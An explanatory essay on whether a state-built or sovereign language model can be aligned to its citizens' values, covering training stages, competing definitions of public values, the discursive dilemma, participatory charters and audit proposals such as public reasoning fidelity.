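# Can a government AI built in one country be aligned to that country's citizens?

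## What is a government AI built for one country, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. A government AI is a language model that a state builds, funds or adopts for public services or official work. A state can get one by buying access to a foreign product, but India, South Korea, Ukraine and others sponsor home-built models, also known as sovereign models. Institutions of one country do most of the development of a sovereign model, and the country presents the result as its own.

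Governments have different reasons for building national AI. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reviewed national AI strategies and found that governments want security, economic growth, better public services, geopolitical advantage and AI that fits national values. South Korea puts more emphasis on capability. Its original target was about 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The Indian government puts more emphasis on fit. In Zee News' *Building indigenous AI rooted in Indian languages key to national growth*, it argues that AI must grow out of local languages, data and rules to serve national priorities and the needs of society. An official at Ukraine's digital ministry, cited in Fakty's *Украина создает собственную языковую модель ИИ* (2026),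 wants a model that gives correct answers about Ukrainian history, the war and the occupied territories, and expects it to cost much less than foreign ones.

The best-known statement of the cultural aim comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip maker NVIDIA. He told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history", he said, according to NVIDIA's account. In the longer passage printed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, "it" refers to a country's data, which the country owns and must refine into a national intelligence. Readers have generally taken "it" to mean a sovereign model instead, as *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does.

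The misreading does Huang little injustice, because at the same event he said that as leader of a developing nation he would first "codify the language, the data of your culture into your own large language model". So the claim is that a culture gets into a model by way of data. What people dispute is the stretch in between, where developers turn the data into a model. (Huang also had something to sell. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies* places the speech at the end of an Asian tour that led to several collaborations on national language models and supercomputers.)

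### How a language model is made

Developers start by collecting text such as web pages, books, computer code and official records, then filter out duplicates, spam and anything they class as low-quality or harmful. People choose the sources and write the filtering rules, and different choices would produce a different collection. РБК-Украина's *От "Дії" до "Мрії"* reports that the team behind Syaivo, Ukraine's national model, is gathering material from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media outlets and universities, and that the state archive service has already handed over more than 10 terabytes.

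The text next goes through a tokenizer, which cuts it into short pieces called tokens. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, can then begin. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. Over a large collection, this happens across trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions. The main human choice at this stage is the mixture, meaning how much of each language and each kind of source to include, and how often to repeat the scarce ones. Chae and colleagues report that English made up roughly 92 to 95 percent of the training data of GPT-3 and Llama 3, two American models.

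Everything after that is post-training, in which a model learns how to answer, what to prefer and what to refuse. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good replies and train the base model to produce similar ones. Whoever writes the replies decides how long, how blunt and how deferential to religion or the state a good reply should be. The writer may well be another language model, in which case the text is called synthetic data.

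The next step is to score the model's answers. In one method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their marks. In another, developers give a general language model, called the judge model, written instructions for scoring the answers. Those instructions may draw on a charter, a written list of principles that the finished model is supposed to follow. Either way, training pushes the model towards answers that score high. The choices are who marks the answers, what guidance the markers get, and what the instructions or the charter contain.

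Developers also decide which requests the model should refuse, and they use more examples and scoring to train it to do so. People have to choose where to draw the line between dangerous requests and merely awkward ones. The last layer is the system prompt, which requires no training. It is a text that whoever runs the service places before every conversation, with instructions about role, tone and forbidden subjects. A ministry can rewrite it in an afternoon, and users normally never see it.

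### Three things called national

How many of those choices fall to people inside the country depends on what "national" means, and officials and companies use that word, like "sovereign", for different arrangements. Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of a sovereign model and settled on three criteria: domestic institutions do most of the development; the training data comes from the country, or developers have selected it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values; and the model is presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. A sovereign model need not be built from scratch, and their list includes a Thai and a Nordic model based on Llama 3, from the American company Meta.

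The most demanding arrangement is for a country's own developers to train a model from scratch, making every choice from the first text collection onwards. India has the clearest current example. The company Sarvam AI presented two models, Sarvam-30B and the larger Sarvam-105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, and its founders stressed that they had built them from scratch instead of tuning someone else's, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam stakes claim in race for sovereign AI*. Through its IndiaAI Mission, the state supports the company with money and computing worth about 2.5 billion rupees. A second company, Chariot, launched its Chariot-1 family under the same programme on November 26, 2026, as IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. Switzerland's Apertus is another example. "From scratch" refers to the model's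 weights, which start as random numbers, but the model can still learn from web pages that Americans wrote or from synthetic data that a foreign model produced.

A cheaper approach is to start with a foreign open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that others can download them and train them further. Ukraine's Syaivo is built this way from Google's Gemma 3, which the team is adapting to the Ukrainian language, local context and history. Kyivstar, a telephone company, is paying for the work and will then give the model to the state. In UNN's *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*, the responsible minister explained this arrangement by saying that public money was needed for the war. The beta test has since been delayed. At the start of December 2026 the public could not yet try the model, and the plan was to finish a test version by the end of the month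 and open it to users and developers in January 2027. The Ukrainian team chooses the added text and the example answers, but Google's staff had already chosen what went into Gemma.

Latam-GPT was built the same way, but for Latin America as a region rather than for a single nation. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads the project, with support from 65 institutions in 15 countries. *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) describes how the team continued pre-training Meta's Llama on regional text, using Amazon's cloud. Launch publicity in February 2026 barely mentioned these foreign components. Even without them, the project would be an awkward case for the question of citizens' values, because it involves the citizens of 15 countries.

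A state may also simply run a foreign model on domestic machines, as Germany's federal administration largely does. Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025), in *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, surveyed its projects in early 2025 and found mainly non-European open models on the administration's own hardware, all used to assist staff. Officials choose the model, the documents it receives and the contents of its system prompt. The arrangement is still spreading. In May 2026 the telephone company Deutsche Telekom and the software company SAP won the contract for a shared federal platform, and KIPITZ, an assistant for civil servants, will be among its first applications, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (2026).

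There are also looser versions of a government AI built for one country. Deutsche Telekom's *Kreis Bergstraße brings AI to field work* (November 2026) describes a district in Hesse that gives about 1,600 employees an assistant running on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in European data centres. The company, too, describes what such administrations need as "sovereign", which here means control over data. Foreign suppliers also appeal to national values. OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector, planned for 2026, "in line with German values of trust and safety".

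A model that a state only hosts is a government AI, but it is hardly home-built. The argument below applies to the other two arrangements and is easiest to make for a model trained from scratch.

### The supporters' argument

Supporters seldom set their case out step by step. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. The public is identifiable. A state serves a definite group of people, its citizens, whereas a global product serves whoever signs up.
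2. Someone can find out what those people value, through surveys, votes, consultations or the laws they live under. The World Values Survey, for one, has for decades put the same questions to samples in many countries.
3. Someone can compare the model with them, for instance by putting the survey's questions to the model and setting its answers beside the people's. A test of this sort is a value audit.
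4. Where the model and the public differ, developers can correct the model by changing the data, the example answers, the scoring or the system prompt, and then test again.

These premises imply that a country can align a model to its citizens, in the sense of bringing the model's answers into line with their values. Where the model is built matters mostly for premise 4, because people who control the training can change more of the model.

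Public bodies already do some of this. Ukraine has a committee of more than 70 specialists to assess Syaivo on language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. Germany's IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates computing policy between the federal government and the states, has published a test design for more than 32 models that includes a "political compass" and a measure of social fairness alongside usual tasks such as summarising and translating. Even a state that only hosts a model could make a crude correction by switching to another if it disliked the answers. Wachsmann and colleagues judge that German officials could replace the models they run with low to moderate effort.

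### The objection

Critics reply that values enter a model no matter where it is built, and through routes that a national programme does not control. Their objection has three parts, which dispute different premises.

The part about data bears on premise 4, the claim that developers can correct the differences. Much of a model's outlook comes from its pre-training text, and no country produces more than a fraction of the text available. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, complained in a written question that outsiders cannot directly trace the origin and structure of the data used to train the big commercial models. A model built domestically from the weights of Llama or Gemma inherits the results of that model's pre-training. Training only on local text may not remove foreign biases either. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained only on Arabic text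 still showed Western biases. Critics argue that if biases are that persistent, further training on example answers from the country may hide them without removing them.

The role of developers bears on premises 1 and 2, that the public is identifiable and that someone can find out its values. In practice, at most a few hundred engineers, paid raters, officials and invited experts decide who counts as the public and what it believes, and their own views can be mistaken for the nation's. This might happen with Ukraine's wish for correct answers about occupied territory, since a ministry at war has a strong interest in what "correct" means, however much its citizens agree with it. Ordinary people do sometimes get a say. In the second round of South Korea's model competition, 185 members of the public and 49 expert users took part in a user evaluation worth 25 points out of 100, according to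 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Benchmarks and a panel of ten experts accounted for the other 75. Some governments would rather the public had no say. Chatham House observes that non-democracies also want AI that fits national values, out of concern for public order and regime survival.

The part about omissions bears on premise 3, that someone can compare the model with the public. A comparison covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. Critics worry about hidden assumptions, value judgements that shape a model's answers although no one stated them or chose them openly. When the official in Hesse asks the assistant for the key points of a property owner's long letter, the assistant selects them by some standard of what matters, which might put the owner's legal claims ahead of the hardship the letter describes. Nobody in the district voted on that standard,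 and a survey about God, family and trust in parliament would be unlikely to reveal it.

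## Whose values count as the citizens' values?

Supporters assume that someone can find out what citizens value. A developer first has to decide what counts as the citizens' values, and there are at least six candidates: the average answer in a survey, the full spread of answers, the majority view, the view people reach after deliberation, the constitution and statutes, and the policy of the elected government. These candidates coincide on most questions that reach a government office. For example, almost everyone wants an assistant to be polite and to give the correct opening hours. The candidates differ on questions about how people ought to live.

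Suppose a woman in an invented country writes to the AI adviser of its national benefits office. Her father needs daily help, and her brother thinks a daughter should give up her job to look after him. She asks whether he is right and what support is available. Pollsters there asked whether adult children have a duty to care for ailing parents themselves, on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In these invented results, 40 percent answered 5, 15 percent 4, 5 percent 3, 10 percent 2 and 30 percent 1. No statute requires children to provide care, and the father is entitled to home help. But the government wants to spend less on home help and won an election promising that families would do more.

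| Target | What the adviser would tell her |
|---|---|
| Average survey answer (3.25) | There is a mild duty, so she should probably do some of the caring |
| Full spread of answers | People here disagree sharply, and these are the main views |
| Majority view (55 percent agree) | She should look after him herself |
| View after deliberation | Nobody knows until people deliberate; perhaps that she should make sure he has care, whoever gives it |
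| Constitution and statutes | She has no legal duty, he is entitled to home help, and this is how to apply |
| Government policy | Families should do what they can before they turn to the state |

### Testing the candidates

The average is the hardest target to defend, although it is the easiest to compute. In the example, it falls near the middle of the scale, where only one person in twenty stands. Real data show a similar problem. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Natalija Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports how American adults responded to ten situations in which an AI system has to favour one of two values. In one, a user with few savings has had a bad day and wants help writing a letter to resign immediately. The assistant can first go through the user's finances, or respect the user's autonomy and write the letter. Across the 1,649 people whose answers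 the researchers kept, the average weights were nearly equal, at about 0.20 each for safety, helpfulness, honesty and autonomy, and 0.16 for equity. But individuals differed in which value they put first: safety for 32.6 percent, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6.

These shares are not estimates for the United States, because the researchers recruited online and set minimum numbers for each political identity. Many of the preferences were also slight. Among people who put safety first, the average lead over their next value was 0.079, less than a single choice in the test was worth. For the few who put equity first, it was 0.203. So an average hides disagreement, and a head count also hides how much people care, which is a weakness of the majority view as a target. In the invented country, the 55 percent might not feel strongly about their opinion,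 while many of the other 45 percent have already given up a job to care for a parent.

Matching the full spread of views avoids both problems but leaves it unclear what a single reply should contain. A model could vary its answers in proportion, telling 55 women in a hundred that they have a duty and 40 that they have none. That would suit a program that simulates surveys, but in a benefits office it would mean giving people in identical situations opposite advice. The model could instead lay out the main positions in every reply. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a public regards as acceptable. Somebody must then decide which views fall within that range, and the woman may reasonably feel that she was given a summary of opinions when she had asked for help.

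Deliberation is meant to address the public's lack of information. Organisers choose a group of citizens by lot, give them evidence and time to argue, and take their considered view as a guide to what the public would think if it were informed. But the rest of the public has not heard the evidence and may not recognise the result as its own. The organisers also choose the experts and the question. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that whoever designs a participatory procedure, including the one they propose for Denmark, makes value-laden choices before any public has authorised them.

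Law has the advantage that people with a recognised mandate have already written it down, and that citizens know how to change it. Developers can also train a model on it directly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model drafts an answer, checks it against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers, then use the principles again to score further answers. *Statutory AI* (2026) describes a version in which the model checks and revises its answers against existing legal provisions instead of the newly written principles used in earlier versions.

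However, the law leaves a lot open. It settles what the woman may claim but not whether her brother is right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that legal, moral and social norms often diverge. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, and talking far too loudly in public may be legal but socially unacceptable. A model needs some way to weigh these norms against one another, and people disagree about how to weigh them as well as about the norms themselves.

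That leaves the elected government's policy, which has a mandate and, unlike a survey, someone to hold responsible. It is plainly the right target for some official work, since a civil servant's drafting assistant should help carry out the policy voters chose. But voters choose between packages of policies, and many who wanted lower spending may never have thought about home help. The policy can also change after the next election, whereas people's views on family duty probably won't. And some governments substitute their own values for the public's. If the adviser discouraged the woman from claiming what her father is legally due, it would be putting government policy ahead of the law.

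For an adviser of this kind, a mixed target seems more sensible than any single one. The adviser would rely on statute when people ask what they can claim, and give some account of how citizens' views vary when they ask what they ought to do. Someone would still have to separate the two kinds of question, and her message contained both in one paragraph.

### How much of this is national?

Survey-based targets also rest on the assumption that the country is the right group to survey. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), of Ghent University in Belgium, tested how far that holds in Europe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the 11th wave of the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions in 2023 and 2024. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek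 each question 20 times, and took each model's most frequent answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered.

Each respondent then received an alignment score for each model, averaged over all questions. The score on a question is 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the model's divided by the number of points on the scale. If a person answers 2 and the model answers 4 on a five-point scale, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Across the whole sample, the ten models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

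The models fitted Sweden best and Bulgaria worst, and the gap between them, about 0.09, was larger than the gap between any two groups within a single social category. Reweighting the samples to give each country roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics hardly shrank the gaps between countries. This gives some support to the case for national models, because it means that being Bulgarian is not just a proxy for being poorer or Orthodox.

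But a person's country alone explained less than a third of the variation in individual scores, ranging from 7.3 percent for Mistral Large to 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other eight models between 15 and 22 percent. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much as country or somewhat less, and adding them to country raised the total to between 27.8 and 42.8 percent. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, the share explained by country fell sharply for most models. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on politics and current affairs may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media.

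Within countries, the models consistently fitted some people better than others. Richer and more educated people scored higher. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the largest shortfall of any social group, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average.

Country explains 7.3 to 27.8 percent of the variation in how far people's answers are from a model's. This is not the share of people's values that is national, because two people on opposite sides of the model's answer can get the same score. The figures also come from models prompted only in English. Some of the remaining 72 to 93 percent must be noise, since people do not answer surveys with perfect consistency, but a good deal of it is disagreement among people in the same country. A developer who moves a model towards the national average could therefore improve the average score and still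 leave some groups as far from the model as before, or further away.

A second problem is that several of the survey's questions concern the rights of gay men and lesbians, and most of the models refused to answer these or answered in favour of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues think this may explain part of the lower fit with religious respondents. If so, one way to raise the score would be to make the model less supportive of equal rights.

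### Why a popular charter can give unpopular answers

A state could let its citizens write the charter instead of copying survey answers. The obvious method is to vote on each clause and keep those that win a majority. This can go wrong even when every voter is consistent, well informed and honest.

In the benefits adviser example, the public might split into three equal groups. Clause P is that children owe care to their ailing parents. Clause Q is that people who owe someone care must give it in person rather than leave it to paid helpers. Together they imply that the woman must look after her father herself.

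| | P: children owe ailing parents care | Q: people must give the care they owe in person | P and Q: she must look after him herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Group 2 | yes | no | no |
| Group 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Group 2 thinks she may meet her duty by arranging home help. Group 3 thinks that only husbands and wives owe each other care, but that they must provide it themselves. Each position is consistent. P and Q each pass with two thirds of the vote, but a model that applied both clauses faithfully would tell the woman to give up her job, an answer that two thirds of the public reject.

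Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The paper also shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgements if it must accept any combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, and decide each proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition.

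Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares two ways to resolve this conflict. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the reasons and accepts whatever follows from them. A charter written clause by clause works this way. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the outcome and leaves the reasons private. List's example is a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat but would vote down every proposed statement of why. For a single decision, leaving out the reasons does little harm. But a language model has to handle millions of questions that nobody voted on, and a list of approved outcomes gives it less guidance than a principle would.

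Raising the threshold for each clause helps less when a charter has many clauses, as charters usually do. If two clauses each need 75 percent support, at least half the public must accept both. But if a charter has ten clauses and a different tenth of the public rejects each one, every clause passes with 90 percent support and no citizen accepts the whole charter. A sensible precaution is to have people vote on sample answers as well as clauses, and to redraft a clause when the two results conflict. This doesn't get round the theorem, but it reveals the conflict before the woman writes in.

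### Collective Constitutional AI and what followed

The best-known attempt to turn public input into a charter is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran in 2023. They asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own through Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation. The organisers made a charter from the results and trained a model on it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with Anthropic's in-house charter in some areas and wanted something different in others.

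*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with several stages, beginning with the choice of a target population. The model trained on the public's charter showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal or even superior. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but whether the model's answers matched what Americans think is a separate test. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also observes that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. Because people voted on rules one at a time, nothing in the voting itself protected the charter from the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on separate questions produce an inconsistent set of judgments.

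Later projects have mostly tried to learn the reasons behind people's preferences. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that OpenAI made changes where they did not. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from a crowd, so that others can inspect the values behind a preference.

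*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows why people's reasons matter as well as their choices. In one example, a user writes a sentence containing two nonsense words, and a human judge chooses between two polite replies that ask for clarification. The judge prefers the longer one, explaining in writing that the shorter one came across as snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the choice might instead infer a principle in favour of detail. The Duke University team therefore collects such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites them as principles, software groups similar ones, and the team keeps those that score best. For the general statements, the grouping method is designed to represent every sizeable body of opinion, not only the largest.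 People who compared the resulting charter with one inferred from preferences alone mostly favoured the new one, though the two made little difference to the trained models' benchmark scores.

It is unclear how much of this has reached the models people use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey mainly about other topics, concludes in passing that efforts to make alignment democratic do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did change its document, although OpenAI itself decided which changes to make.

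Beltoft and colleagues propose a way for a state to bind itself more firmly. Citizens would propose and challenge the clauses of a charter, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them, marking each as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested clause keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, with the same standing and a note of who advanced it. A clause qualifies as contested only if the disagreement survives informed deliberation, comes from an identifiable group of people and concerns values, not facts. The family-duty clause would likely qualify. Developers would choose how the model handles a contested clause. They could have it present both views, use the majority's wording by default, or pass the question to a human official. An underdetermined clause deliberately leaves the matter open until someone knows where and how the model will be used.

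The researchers simulated this process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens drawn by lot. Even when 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert harmful clauses, at least 95 percent of runs produced a charter that was at least 90 percent harmless. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every developer acts in good faith. When at least three quarters of the citizens were malicious, a committee with no developers produced an almost entirely harmful charter, while one with 75 percent developers produced an almost entirely harmless one. The simulation also labels every clause as harmful or harmless, and committee members usually identify the hidden label correctly, whereas people in real disputes over values disagree about which clauses are harmful.

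### Fair principles, majorities and a floor of rights

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue, according to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and Constitutional AI all lack political legitimacy as ways to settle a model's answers to moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a model, and that who should choose the norms is a separate question. Any of the techniques could equally well implement norms chosen by a public vote or by a panel of philosophers.

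Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who has been influential in this debate, argues that because people hold a variety of reasonable moral beliefs, even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who weren't persuaded. The task is therefore to find a fair way for people to choose principles while they continue to disagree about morality. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with the principles that come out of fair processes, because its operation has to be justifiable to the people it affects.

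One fair process Gabriel considers is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People choosing principles for the benefits adviser would not know whether they were the father, the daughter, the brother or a taxpayer. They would probably want the adviser to explain the home help clearly and not press anyone to give up a job. The brother could object that this result favours people who value independence, and that the procedure was never neutral. Gabriel's approach moves much of the disagreement from the principles to the process. This is still progress, because people who cannot agree on family duty may agree on how to decide what a public office should tell people about it.

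The blogger Andy Masley argues in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that a model should not express the majority's values. Masley distinguishes two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy lets people with very different beliefs share control over how they are governed without forcing one another into a single way of life. Homogenising democracy aims to discover the values of the good majority and organise society around them. Masley imagines a town where 80 percent of residents are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim. If residents may vote on everything that anyone builds there, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. A model whose values came from a vote would treat minorities the same way. Masley adds that such a model would be less accurate and much more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI expect. It would express doubt about evolution and describe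 Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, more favourably. Masley would rather have different communities build their own models.

The mosque is the strongest of these examples, because more information about Islam would not necessarily change the vote. Evolution is a question of fact, so respecting the public's values doesn't require polling the public on it. Views of Davis may partly reflect ignorance, as Masley concedes, which is as much a reason for public deliberation as a reason not to follow majorities.

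Masley is also writing about private products, which people can refuse to use, whereas a benefits office has no competitor. Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for democratic control is that it could prevent some people from illegitimately coercing others through an AI system, but they stress that its defenders must first show that alignment can coerce users at all. That is easier to show when the user depends on the office for money. Citizens' inability to go elsewhere strengthens their claim to a say over the model and, equally, the case for limiting what a majority may do with it. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

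One proposal is therefore to let citizens decide the model's values, but only above a floor of rights that protects everyone. Suppose that 70 percent of people in the invented country think foreigners should wait five years for child benefit, although the law entitles them to it on arrival. A foreign mother asks the adviser whether she can claim. An adviser aligned to the majority might answer her correctly but grudgingly, or fail to mention a supplement that it would have mentioned to a citizen. She had no vote on the adviser's values, and survey practice does not settle whether hers should count. The European Social Survey aims to cover everyone aged 15 and over who lives in a private household, whatever their citizenship, so it includes her but leaves out people in care homes.

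In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI in public institutions must support citizens' rights, meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to the worst-off. Because he refers to "citizens", it is unclear whether these requirements protect the foreign mother. Human rights would cover her, and Gabriel has defended them elsewhere as a possible basis for alignment. He also accepts that a technology may need built-in limits on oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports. Beltoft and colleagues set a similar limit in their charter by treating clauses grounded in human rights as settled from the start.

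A relativist will reply that this lets other countries impose their values, which sovereign AI was supposed to end. If justice is whatever a society takes it to be, there is no outside standard by which to call 70 percent of a country unjust, and "human rights" are just some other countries' values. But people have defended human rights from within African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions, which weakens the claim that these rights belong only to some countries. Agreement is much broader, though, on protection from violence than on anything like child benefit. And if no standard stands above a society's own, then neither does the rule that outsiders must respect the majority's wishes. A society also includes the people who disagree with its majority. The Muslims in Masley's town have their own values and community, and relativism gives no reason why the larger group's values should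 govern them.

The democratic reply is harder to answer. Its proponents accept that majorities can be unjust, but they object that if engineers or philosophers set the floor, a few unelected people overrule the public in the name of rights that the public might interpret differently. They think the proper remedy for a bad majority is to persuade it. This objection has force against a floor that developers invent, but much less against one that is already law, since legislatures and courts made it in public and citizens can amend it. The foreign mother's entitlement is a statute. A majority that wants to abolish it can elect a parliament to do so, but until then, a model that quietly carried out the majority's wish would be changing the law without a vote.

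However, a legal floor protects minorities only as well as the law behind it. If a country's statutes discriminate, or its courts do what the government tells them, a minimum that protects minorities has to come from treaties or from developers refusing to build certain things. The democratic objection then applies in full, unless the minority was also shut out of making the law, in which case the majority has a weak claim to speak for democracy.

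## Why might a home-built model be easier to check?

Once a country has decided what mix of opinion, law and rights its model should follow, somebody has to check whether the model follows it. Supporters think this is where a home-built model has its clearest advantage. Suppose the invented country trains its benefits adviser in a state laboratory, while a neighbouring country rents a similar adviser from a foreign company.

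### The case for building at home

A laboratory building an AI adviser for its own country knows who the adviser is for. The national statistics office can survey a random sample of the people who might use it and state the margin of error. For a product sold worldwide, only the company has a list of users. The people surveyed at home will often disagree, but auditors can measure that disagreement within a population whose size and make-up they know.

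The laboratory also works under one country's laws. If the law entitles the woman's father to home help, an auditor can mark the adviser's reply right or wrong without taking a side on family duty. A product sold worldwide has to satisfy many governments, and a change made for one may remain in the version sold to the others. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a US Office of Management and Budget memo on how federal agencies should buy language models, lets agencies ask which parts of the training took place abroad and what the supplier changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including California's as well as China's.

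Access to the training is the most important advantage. An auditor who can only put questions to a finished model sees what it answers and has to guess why. Suppose the adviser keeps steering people away from home help. With the laboratory's files, the auditor could search the example answers for the same tendency, read the instructions to the raters, and compare the base model with the finished one to find the stage at which the tendency appeared. With the weights, the auditor could also keep a fixed copy and repeat the test a year later. A state can order its own laboratory to hand all this over. Developers in the United States have no legal duty to disclose what shapes their models' character, according to Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*

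Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, early advocates of public AI, argued in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, June 2023) that buying or licensing private models would not be enough for the American government, because a buyer can neither see in detail nor control how a model works and is trained. They wanted the government to fund and direct its own programme, with expertise inside federal agencies, public input and political oversight. They conceded that political constraints and the lack of competition might make the result worse or slower to improve, but thought wider access justified that risk.

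Someone also has to answer for what the auditors find. If the laboratory's adviser misleads people, legislators can question the minister, voters can remove the government, and a claimant can go to court. A post about AI that helps agencies award contracts, on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, points out that American administrative law presupposes a human official who understood the basis of a decision and can explain it on the record. An official can hardly do that if the explanation is in a supplier's confidential files. Another post on the blog describes a similar conflict over SweetREX, an AI tool that the federal housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used in work on regulations, and which the government did not build entirely itself. The law on making regulations requires openness, while the law on purchasing favours quick commercial deals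 that often include no thorough check of transparency.

Finally, a state that trained a model can retrain it when the public objects. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Spain's public model, ALIA, had a rocky reception after its release in January 2025, and that the project released a more refined version that December. A government that rents its model can complain, but the supplier decides whether to act, and leaving may be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts signed by California, Florida and Utah, and found that some span a decade or more.

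### Public reasoning fidelity

In July 2026, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley's school of public policy published the most detailed plan for checking a government's AI against its public. Their plan, called public reasoning fidelity, tests whether a model decides hard cases as a representative group of people would, and for similar reasons.

Congress would first create a standing Commission on Public AI Use, with a separate committee for each kind of government work. The committee for courts, for example, might include former judges, practising lawyers, court administrators, technologists and members of the public. Each committee would write hypothetical cases like those that officials in its field decide. It would keep the cases sealed until the test so that developers could not train models on them. It would also prepare a factual record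 for each case, put the jargon into plain language and set out the competing arguments.

Next, a panel drawn by lot and balanced to mirror the relevant population reads the record, decides each case and gives its reasons. That population need not be the whole electorate. For a model used in immigration decisions, Frazier and Reddie want the panel to reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. The models receive the same material as the panel, and the committee compares each model's outcome and reasoning with the panel's, including the concerns each raised, the priorities each set and the limits each placed on its own principles.

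Suppose that in one of the sealed cases, an old man applied for home help two weeks late because his daughter was in hospital. The panel accepts the application because the delay harmed nobody and the family could not have avoided it. One model accepts it for the same reasons. Another accepts it because a refusal would probably lead to an appeal that cost more than the help. A test of outcomes would rate the two models equally, but the second would be a poor guide to the next case, in which the applicant is too confused to appeal. Frazier and Reddie would give the second model a lower score, though they offer no formula for combining outcome and reasoning. The reasons a model writes down also may not be what produced its answer.

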